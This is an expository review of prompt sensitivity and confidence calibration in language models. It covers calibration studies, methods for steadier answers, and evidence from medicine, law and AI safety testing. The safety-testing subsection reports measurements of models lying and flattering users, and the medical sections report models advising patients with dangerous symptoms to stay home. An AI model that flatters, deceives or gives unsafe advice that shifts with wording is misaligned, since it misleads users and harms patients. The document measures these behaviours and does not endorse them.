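A confidence figure should be consistent with the choices a model makes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass earned nothing. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays on average when

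p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

At 90% confidence, answering would earn an average of 0.7 points, so a consistent model should never pass. The models stated 90 or more in 87% of their replies, but passed in 27% of those replies. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions to answer or pass, and 0.25 between labels and decisions. The correlations for the numbers were low partly because so many of the numbers were near the top of the scale and varied little. Larger models may be more consistent.

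Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found similar conflicts in larger models. On 250 logic problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo reported a confidence of 100 for every answer but got only 62% and 66% right. Pawitan and Holmes also measured how often the models kept their answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about causes when asked to reconsider.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
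|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of 95 or more | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| Kept the answer after "Please think again carefully" | 83% | 39% | 13% |
| Kept the answer after stating confidence and then hearing that double-checking was routine | 98% | 65% | 98% |

Mistral kept 13% of its answers after a simple request to check them, and 98% after a request that presented the check as routine and came after the model had stated its confidence. Pawitan and Holmes also used the routine wording without first asking for confidence. The models then changed their answers less often than after the simple request, but more often than when they had first stated their confidence.

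Whether a model kept its first answer was still some indication of whether that answer was right. After the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo's first answers were right 89% of the time when it kept them and about 58% of the time when it changed them. Betting odds were less useful. GPT-4o offered even odds on 55% of the questions, which would imply 50% confidence, but it may have misunderstood the request for odds.

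### When to ask, and whose answer it is

If a model must state its confidence before answering, the figure can reflect only the question, as P(IK) does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides evidence that stated confidence normally forms after the answer. Changing the hidden state that produces the answer's first token barely affected the stated confidence, but changing the state just after the answer did affect it.

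*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, where the prompts didn't name a source, models that had answered a question wrongly gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The form of the answer had a larger effect, as models gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's standard form than under another accepted name.

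### Comparing stated confidence with token probability

Published comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. One reason is that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four question sets. It varies only the text used to calculate the token probability, keeping the answers, their marks and the stated confidence fixed.

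| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer and confidence | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better in the first row and worse in the second, although the model's replies are identical. Counting only clear results, which method was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The count was also 8 for calibration error. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

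Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence in AUROC. Without that instruction, a model might normally begin with a full sentence, which would make a one-word answer improbable. In a multiple-choice format, where even the basic prompt asked for a single letter, rewording never changed which method had the higher AUROC.

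### Why both sets of findings can be true

Xia and colleagues found high robustness because they kept the confidence request the same and measured how much each reported confidence changed. The studies that found inconsistency mostly changed the request, and several measured whether the answers kept the same ranking by confidence. A model that mostly reports a few round numbers can do well when judged on the size of the changes but badly when judged on the ranking.

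For example, suppose a model rates its confidence in ten answers under two wordings. It gives answer 1 a confidence of 90% under the first wording and answer 2 a confidence of 90% under the second, and all its other ratings are 95%. Eight answers keep the same rating and two change by five points, so robustness is 0.995. But the correlation between the two sets of ratings is −0.11, because the answer with the lowest confidence is different under each wording. A developer who sent the least confident answer to a person for checking would send a different answer depending on the wording.

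Very similar requests tend to produce similar rankings. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their answers to 100 questions from 0 to 1 under two close wordings, and the ratings under the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Sampling noise could explain some of the remaining disagreement, and a high correlation doesn't rule out one wording raising or lowering all the ratings. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B, six to eight of the ten internal components that most influenced stated confidence were the same when the request was reworded.

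### A procedure for comparable figures

1. Get the answer first, then ask for confidence in a second call that contains the question and the exact answer. If the finished product will produce both in one response, test that version separately.
2. Use the same request throughout, and define the scale. For example: "Give the probability that this answer is correct, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Reply with the number only." A scale from 0 to 20 is a reasonable alternative, but don't mix figures from the two.
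3. Present all answers in the same way, with the same stated source and a similar length and style.
4. Count how often each figure appears. If nearly all of them are 95 or 100, the model can separate the answers into only about two groups.
5. Ask for confidence in a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to each of a few hundred questions. Report how often the right one gets the higher figure, and how often they tie.
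6. Repeat the original request on the same answers, then try a second wording. Compare the change between wordings with the change between repeats, and report both the average change and the rank correlation.
7. For a comparison with token probability on the model's own answers, calculate that probability in the prompt that produced them. Report AUROC alongside calibration error, and publish the full text of every prompt.

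## Ways to make answers and confidence steadier

A developer can make a model's answers steadier by using a fixed prompt, combining several answers or training the model, but none of these methods guarantees that the answers are right. Developers need separate methods to improve reported confidence, because a model can answer consistently and still report a misleading confidence level.

### Fixing the prompt and settings

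Using one tested prompt, model version, temperature and reasoning level for every request requires no extra calls and makes results repeatable, apart from the variation that remains even at temperature zero. But it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording. A developer who always sends "Choose the correct option" won't see which answers would have changed with "Select the best answer", and users will still phrase their own questions in different ways.

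Programs that search for a good prompt, such as DSPy and GEPA, have the same drawback. *The Wording Effect* (2026) points out that they keep the best prompt and discard the rest, so the variation between prompts never appears in the reported score.

The best prompt on average is rarely the best for every question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four small models and attributed 54% of the variation in results on individual examples to the interaction between prompt and example, meaning that a wording that helped with one example often hurt with another.

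Changing how the software reads the answer can help more. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models 52 tasks in different layouts, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy varied less when a program picked the permitted answer that the model gave the highest probability than when the model wrote its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across layouts fell from 16 points to 1.5. Hua and colleagues found that picking the most probable option made this model less stable, but their templates asked for answers in different forms, whereas the worked examples in *When Punctuation Matters* showed the model which form to use.

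### Voting over repeats

Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same prompt and returning the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early gain from 56.5% to 74.4% accuracy on school maths problems for PaLM 540B, an older Google model, with 40 answers per problem.

Newer models may gain much less from voting because their repeated answers already agree. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) had three GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3 Flash mark 900 conversations with maths students. Increasing the number of votes from one to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. For the largest GPT-5.4 model without reasoning, agreement with human markers (Cohen's kappa) rose only from 0.701 to 0.714. At Frohn's estimated prices, seven votes cost about $22.50 per 1,000 judgments. A single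 call with low reasoning cost $3.95 and reached a kappa of 0.760, although the same setting made the two smaller GPT models less accurate.

Voting also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% of the time with it. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on that set in both settings. Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

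### Voting over reworded prompts

A vote across several wordings of a prompt can correct an error specific to one wording. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives the wrong answer 80% of the time under wording 1 and the right answer 80% of the time under each of four other wordings. The table shows the chance that the right answer wins the vote.

| Calls | All with wording 1 | Split equally among the five wordings |
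|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 85% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 98% |

Repeating wording 1 only makes its most common answer, which is wrong, more certain to win the vote. When the calls are split across the wordings, four fifths of the votes come from wordings that produce the right answer most often.

However, if the developer had chosen one of the four better wordings, five repeats of it would have given the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the mixed vote. A mixed vote also can't correct a mistake that the model makes under most wordings.

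*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the majority answer of a committee of models cannot change if more than half of the members give the same answer under every permitted change to the input. The proof covers only stability, so the majority answer may still be wrong.

Averaging probabilities is riskier than counting votes when one prompt is very poor. Suppose three prompts give the right option probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05. The right option wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.42, so averaging picks the wrong one. Seleznyov and colleagues found that averaging over layouts narrowed the gap between the best and worst layouts in four of eight models but lowered accuracy, because one layout sometimes did badly. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) cites methods that weight each prompt by its accuracy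 on labelled questions, which should limit the effect of a poor prompt.

Each wording of a question should go in a separate conversation. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), asking a reworded question as a follow-up lowered accuracy by 15.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on maths questions and by about 3% for GPT-4o on general knowledge.

### Reducing the effect of layout

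Mixture of Formats is a way to make answers less sensitive to layout when a prompt contains worked examples. It gives each example a different layout, so the model is less likely to treat one layout as part of the task. The prompt also tells the model to rewrite each example in another layout. The method requires no extra calls or training, but it may make prompts and responses longer.

*Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 16 datasets with ten versions of each prompt, and gives detailed results for Llama 3 70B on six of them. On those six, the gap between the model's best and worst prompts averaged 15 points with ordinary prompts and 7 with mixed formats, and the worst prompt improved on every dataset. On one dataset, accuracy ranged from 14% to 23% with ordinary prompts and from 71% to 80% with mixed formats,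 so the ordinary prompts had probably left the task unclear. Ordinary prompts did better on some of the other datasets, and Ngweta and colleagues could not explain why. The four models tested are all now old.

Developers who can see token probabilities can use Batch Calibration, which corrects a prompt's bias towards particular answers. Suppose half the reviews in a batch are positive, but with a given prompt the model assigns an average probability of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative". One review scores 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative". Dividing each score by the average for that label gives 0.86 and 1.33, so the answer changes to "negative".

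This method needs no labelled data and almost no extra computation. In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, it raised accuracy in all eight models and narrowed the gap between prompt layouts in six. But it assumes that the answers are fairly evenly divided among the classes. When 90% of the examples belonged to one class, its performance fell more than that of any other method they tested.

### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

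Training adds no computation per question, but it requires access to the model's weights. In consistency training, the developer trains the model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt.

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer more consistently without using an answer key. When a model gave the same answer under more than half of the prompt variants, they trained it to give that answer under all of them. The training also pulled less confident responses towards confident ones. Across 11 classification datasets, agreement between variants rose by an average of 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone produced similar gains of 11.7 and 8.4 points.

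The method can reinforce mistakes when the majority is wrong. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87%, but the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Gains may also be smaller on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. The gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance. Training on varied prompts, with one template per batch, raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst prompts from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that also penalised differences between outputs or hidden states rarely did better. For the two Llama models, the penalty on outputs made responses more alike on familiar tasks but not on new ones.

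Different wordings can also push a model's parameters in opposite directions during training. Sadrieh and Štefánik found such conflicts in 57% to 64% of the model's parameters. Sadrieh resolved the conflicts before each update, which nearly halved the variance on individual examples with little loss of accuracy. This worked for models whose parameters could all change during training.

The larger models tested often benefited less from training. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 labelled search results, using a single instruction. Variation across other instructions fell by 54% to 71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but did not change reliably in the 8-billion-parameter model. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest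 models.

### Asking the model to restate the question

A model can also rewrite a question in its own words before answering, as in *Rephrase and Respond* (2023). If it turns several wordings into the same question, its answers should vary less. This adds some text to a single call, or requires a second call if the developer wants to check the new question first.

There is little evidence that restating the question makes answers steadier. Hejabi and colleagues describe a related method from 2024, in which a small model rewrites questions in a form that suits the main model. It improved accuracy, but that doesn't show that different wordings get the same answer. Neither Seleznyov and colleagues nor Sadrieh and Štefánik included restating in their comparisons. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, a similar change to the prompt, has had little effect on sensitivity to wording.

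Restating a question can also change its meaning, as when GPT-4o turned one-way mathematical statements into two-way ones. The model might then consistently answer the wrong question. A tester should both compare the restated questions with the originals and count how often answers reverse.

### Recalibrating confidence

Recalibration replaces a confidence figure with the accuracy a developer has measured for answers with similar figures. If the developer has token probabilities, they can use temperature scaling. If they have only the model's text, a lookup table is enough, and they could build it from, for example, 500 labelled answers from the intended use.

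| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 95 | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 90 or less | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Once the table is built, using it requires no further calls. The table doesn't show which 60 of the 300 answers in the first row are wrong, because they all have the same confidence. The last row is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%.

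The labelled answers used to convert stated confidence into expected accuracy must come from the kind of questions the model will be asked in use. Models seem to state roughly the same confidence on easy and hard questions, so a conversion table based on easy ones would greatly overstate accuracy on hard ones.

A developer with more labelled data can train a separate model to estimate confidence. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz De Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 12 models with four prompt styles. The approach gave better calibration than token probabilities or stated confidence, and worked best when the prompts included worked examples.

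Developers need to repeat recalibration whenever the model, prompt or temperature changes, because each change can alter the link between confidence and accuracy:

- A new model might be right 85% of the time when it states 95, while the old one was right 70% of the time.
- A new prompt can change the figures themselves, because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it.
- A new temperature changes agreement rates and can change how often the model's answers are right.

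Changing the reasoning mode can even reverse the relationship between answer probability and correctness. Althoubi found that Qwen3-8B's higher-probability answers were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. Confidence scores fitted with reasoning off and then used with it on would be highest for the answers most likely to be wrong.

Recalibration can control the error rate among accepted answers, but a poor prompt can still reduce the share of correct answers that are accepted. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that accepts only the more confident answers, to keep the error rate among them near a target. With Qwen3-32B, that error rate stayed near the target under three prompts. The model made more errors with one of the three, and the method then accepted fewer of its correct answers.

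### Comparing confidence in rival answers

A model may state high confidence in several answers that can't all be right. DINCO, a method from Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, uses this inconsistency to correct the figure without labelled data. The model generates rival answers and rates each one in a separate call. The software then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total:

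normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cᵢ is the confidence in rival i. The weight wᵢ is lower if rival i repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the original answer. A small language model calculates these weights.

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence that an actor was born in 1980, 60% for 1990 and 50% for 1985. These add up to 200%, so its normalised confidence in 1980 is 90 / 200 = 45%. DINCO averages this with the share of sampled answers that give the same year. If three of five sampled answers are 1980, the final confidence is (45% + 60%) / 2 = 52.5%.

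Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on short factual questions, using five sampled answers and five rival answers. The table gives calibration error first, then AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.409, 0.617 |
| Agreement rate | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.170, 0.748 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.089, 0.786 | 0.088, 0.762 |
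| DINCO with text only | Not reported | 0.161, 0.605 | 0.079, 0.697 |

With token probabilities, DINCO had better calibration and discrimination than the agreement rate for all three models. With text alone, DINCO had better calibration but worse discrimination. The agreement rate is therefore the better choice for finding the answers most in need of checking when only text is available.

For Qwen3-8B, DINCO used 32% more computation than sampling ten answers, but it did better than an agreement rate based on 100 sampled answers. DINCO depends heavily on recognising duplicate rivals. Without the weights used for this, its calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.130, and the error of the normalised confidence alone rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

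### Choosing by access and budget

Developers with more access can also use the methods in the rows above theirs.

| Access | About one call per question | About ten calls per question | With labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Fixed prompt, mixed formats, restated question | Vote over reworded prompts, agreement rate | Lookup table for confidence |
| Token probabilities | Batch Calibration, choice among permitted answers | DINCO | Temperature scaling |
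| Weights | Training on the model's own majority answers | Voting with the trained model | Training on varied prompts |

When only the model's text output is available and the budget is small, a fixed prompt and a lookup table are a sensible start. With a budget of ten calls, running each of five wordings twice will usually be more useful than running one wording ten times, because it can expose errors tied to a particular wording. More than ten calls may add little. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, agreement rates were best calibrated at ten runs for most models and tended to become overconfident with more.

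A developer can make fewer calls by trying two of the ten wordings first and the other eight only if the two answers differ. If they differ on 10% of questions, the average is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 calls per question. However, the developer will miss errors that both wordings share.

Training makes more sense when a system handles many questions. Voting over ten calls per question adds nine million calls for a million questions, whereas the amount of training needed doesn't grow with the number of questions. The developer still has to recalibrate afterwards, because training produces a new model.

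## Findings from medicine, law and AI safety testing

A reversed answer can affect whether a patient sees a doctor, whether an insurer pays a claim, or whether a model appears honest in a safety test. Researchers in medicine, law and AI safety have reworded prompts and counted the changed decisions, but only some also measured how often decisions change when the prompt stays the same.

### Patient messages and treatment advice

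Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages without changing the symptoms. The messages came from Reddit posts and from cancer cases written by GPT-4. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med replied to them at a temperature of 0.7. A program then extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should get a test or referral.

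The researchers also repeated the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. The table shows the remaining changes for the first decision, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamations and emphatic words ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedging words ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
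| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so the average again did not show the reversals. But the errors became more dangerous, because more patients who needed care received advice from the models to stay at home.

The cause of the changes is less certain. The researchers repeated only the original messages, so part of the excess may come from advice that varies more between runs on the altered messages. Their results at temperature zero don't settle this, because they assume in the text that unaltered messages produce no changes, but their table lists 24%. Tone can also carry information, and a doctor might reasonably respond to signs of distress.

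*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared models with ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. Answers were scored against the majority view of three physicians on the original message. GPT-4o matched that view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). With emotional or colloquial wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original messages, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points.

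Some rewrites may have changed the case itself, so the researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. On these cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across changes of tone and gender, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but this comparison favours them because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' majority was stable.

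Most models in the follow-up recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered messages often made this worse. In the earlier study, altered messages led models to recommend too little care. The two studies used different models and scoring, so we can't predict from either result whether another model will recommend too much care or too little.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. Most had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ and wrote their own messages to the model. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme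 case. Chance could also explain the difference, because the researchers didn't repeat each message.

A more common problem was missing information. When the models received a full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Paraphrasing a complete question doesn't test for missing information. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so tests with simulated patients would have made the models look more useful than they were.

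### Sampling noise in medical decisions

Newer models' medical answers also vary, but much of the variation occurs even when the question's wording stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about treatments, wording each question both positively ("Does X work for Y?") and negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). The models received the same clinical trial summaries each time. An LLM judge then determined each answer's conclusion about the evidence.

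Answers to the two wordings reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question. Changing the wording therefore added about four percentage points to the roughly 24% disagreement between repeated answers. In conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, it added about eight points. Some of the disagreement between repeated answers may come from the judge, which had to choose between "higher", "lower", "same" and "uncertain". Replacing technical terms with plain language made no significant difference.

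Repeating a prompt can change the cancer treatment a model recommends. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, submitted 107 real cases of cancers such as pancreatic and bile duct cancer to four models, four times each. The models chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, surveillance and further evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro's answer differed from its first in 12.8% of repeats and GPT-4o's in 30.2%, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between.

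The researchers used the companies' public chat services at their default settings, so the figures reflect what a doctor using those services might see. Which model agreed best with the hospital's specialists also depended on whether the researchers scored each model's first answer or the most common of its four answers.

Two clinical studies compared temperatures of 0 and 0.1. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (2026), a GPT model screened 400 students for depression five times at each setting. Its decisions varied across the five runs for 15.5% of the students at 0 and 16.5% at 0.1. For a Gemini model, the figures were 1.0% and 0.8%, although the two models had almost the same F1 score. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026), diagnoses at the two temperatures agreed in 97.5% of 1,536 pairs. Model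 choice mattered far more than this small change in temperature, but neither comparison shows the effect of a larger change.

Some models are much more consistent on ethical decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each model answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times on at least half the cases. In a separate check of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, paraphrasing reversed fewer than 9% of decisions, a rate not clearly different from that for repeating the same prompt.

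In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes from a panel of 25 physicians. The models' agreement rates were high in these cases too, about the same as in the others, so a user who treated the agreement rate as confidence would get no warning that doctors disagree.

### Reported confidence in medical answers

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models to state their confidence in answers to 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The average calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, the error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

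Some of the measured error is due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 90% on every question, its calibration error on 100 questions would still average about 0.024. Boie and colleagues also worded their request for confidence confusingly, asking models to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer but defining 100 as certain. They used only this wording, so a clearer request might have produced different figures.

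*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) reported worse results for older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when they explained radiology reports to patients. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was at most 0.124, and they presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence.

Agreement between repeated diagnoses can be a more useful signal. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026), a system accepted a diagnosis only if the similarity between its repeated answers reached 0.90. With three runs per case, it accepted 51.7% of cases and got 97.5% of those right. With ten runs, it accepted 46.3% and got 99.6% of those right. The number of cases that passed a given threshold also depended on the temperature and on the program that compared the diagnoses.

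### Questions about the meaning of legal texts

US judges often decide what a contract or law means by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning and defended the practice in a separate opinion.

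*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) sets out Newsom's argument that models can make useful predictions about how ordinary people use words because they learn from a vast range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and online comments. In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", he suggested more modestly that models could supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel add that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

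Purushothama and colleagues tested these ideas on 138 insurance disputes. For each dispute, about 30 people had already judged whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers gave every dispute to 15 models in nine forms. The table shows how often five of the forms led a model to the opposite of its majority reading, the one it gave most often.

| Form of the question | Answers against the model's majority reading |
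|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

The models gave the same reading across all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. But even GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave its majority reading on an average of only 7.4 of the nine forms.

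A bias towards one reply probably explains many of these reversals. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would find that the policy applied under five of the forms and didn't under the other four. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, the pattern this bias would produce, so its answers reveal almost nothing about what the contracts mean.

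Some of the forms would also confuse people. "Yes" is an ambiguous reply to "Is John not covered?", and the people in the earlier survey did not answer all nine forms. But the confusing forms don't explain all the disagreement. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four forms whose answers most often differed from the majority, the answers to the remaining five were unanimous only 33% of the time.

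The results give Newsom's argument some support. With the plainest form of the question, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. With the probability cut-off that best fit the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". So the model had learned something about ordinary usage. But a lawyer could try several forms of a question and show the court only the one with a helpful answer, so the results count against Hoffman and Arbel's claim about misuse.

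The test differs slightly from Newsom's method, because he asked open questions about what a word means, whereas the researchers used the probability of the first token of a forced reply. Apart from GPT-4, they also chose models with little training beyond next-word prediction and following instructions, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

According to Purushothama and colleagues, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five problems from Hoffman and Arbel's work and found considerable sensitivity to wording across various models and ways of processing their answers.

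Language models can also change their answers to legal questions when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 hard questions based on real cases and asked models which party should win. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each sometimes chose a different winner when given exactly the same question again.

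Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet ready for use in judges' chambers. The tests support this conclusion for a judge who relies on one answer to one prompt. They support it less strongly for a judge who words the question in many ways and publishes every answer, though that judge would often get conflicting answers.

### Tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery

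Safety testers use prompts to measure tendencies such as lying or flattering the user. In July 2026, a small team spent five days testing whether rewording the prompts changes these measurements. They used two prompts each from existing tests of honesty and persuasion, and three for their own test of flattery. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 kinds of variation, from typos to changes in sentiment and framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and LLM judges scored the responses.

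The same variation could raise a score for one model or test and lower it for another. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised flattery scores. This increase was smaller for more capable models, but that trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. Overall, more capable models were not clearly steadier, and changes in sentiment or framing did not clearly have larger effects than typos.

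The small number of repeats accounts for some of the noise. If a model lies in half its responses, an estimate based on four responses has a standard error of 25 percentage points. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The team acknowledged that singling out hypothetical framing risked cherry-picking. A hypothetical question may also differ in substance from a real one, so wording may not explain all of the increase. Still, on the flattery test, almost every model's score varied more between wordings than between repeats, so wording probably had some effect.

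This matters for any claim about a model's character, such as "this model is honest", that rests on one wording. Repeating the same prompt reduces sampling noise but leaves the effect of the wording in place. If a tester uses k wordings and n repeats of each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(σ_w² / k + σ_r² / (k × n))

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the model's true rate across wordings, and σ_r is the typical standard deviation between repeats of one wording. Suppose a model flatters users 30% of the time on average, with σ_w at 15 percentage points and σ_r at 43. The standard error is 15.6 points with 100 repeats of one wording. Spreading the same 100 responses evenly over ten wordings reduces it to 6.4 points.

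*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026) measures whether models rate humans and AI differently on eight qualities. Results from one half of the repeats correlated at 0.98 with results from the other half, but results from different prompt templates correlated at only 0.53 on average. A tester who used a single template would have seen almost perfect reliability and could have reported an attitude that largely disappeared under another template.

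Testers also need prompts that cover a wide range of situations, because two prompts about honesty can't represent honesty in general, however many ways a tester rewords them. They still need to run each prompt more than once, since a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another.

### Common patterns and replaced models

In all three fields, some of the clearest effects came from changing a question's framing. Negation caused many of the reversals in the legal test, and hypothetical framing raised flattery scores. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models on medical images, found that reversal rates differed by a factor of 11 between models. Reversals were most common when a paraphrase switched between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding, and least common when it replaced single words. Testers should therefore include changes of framing among their prompt variants.

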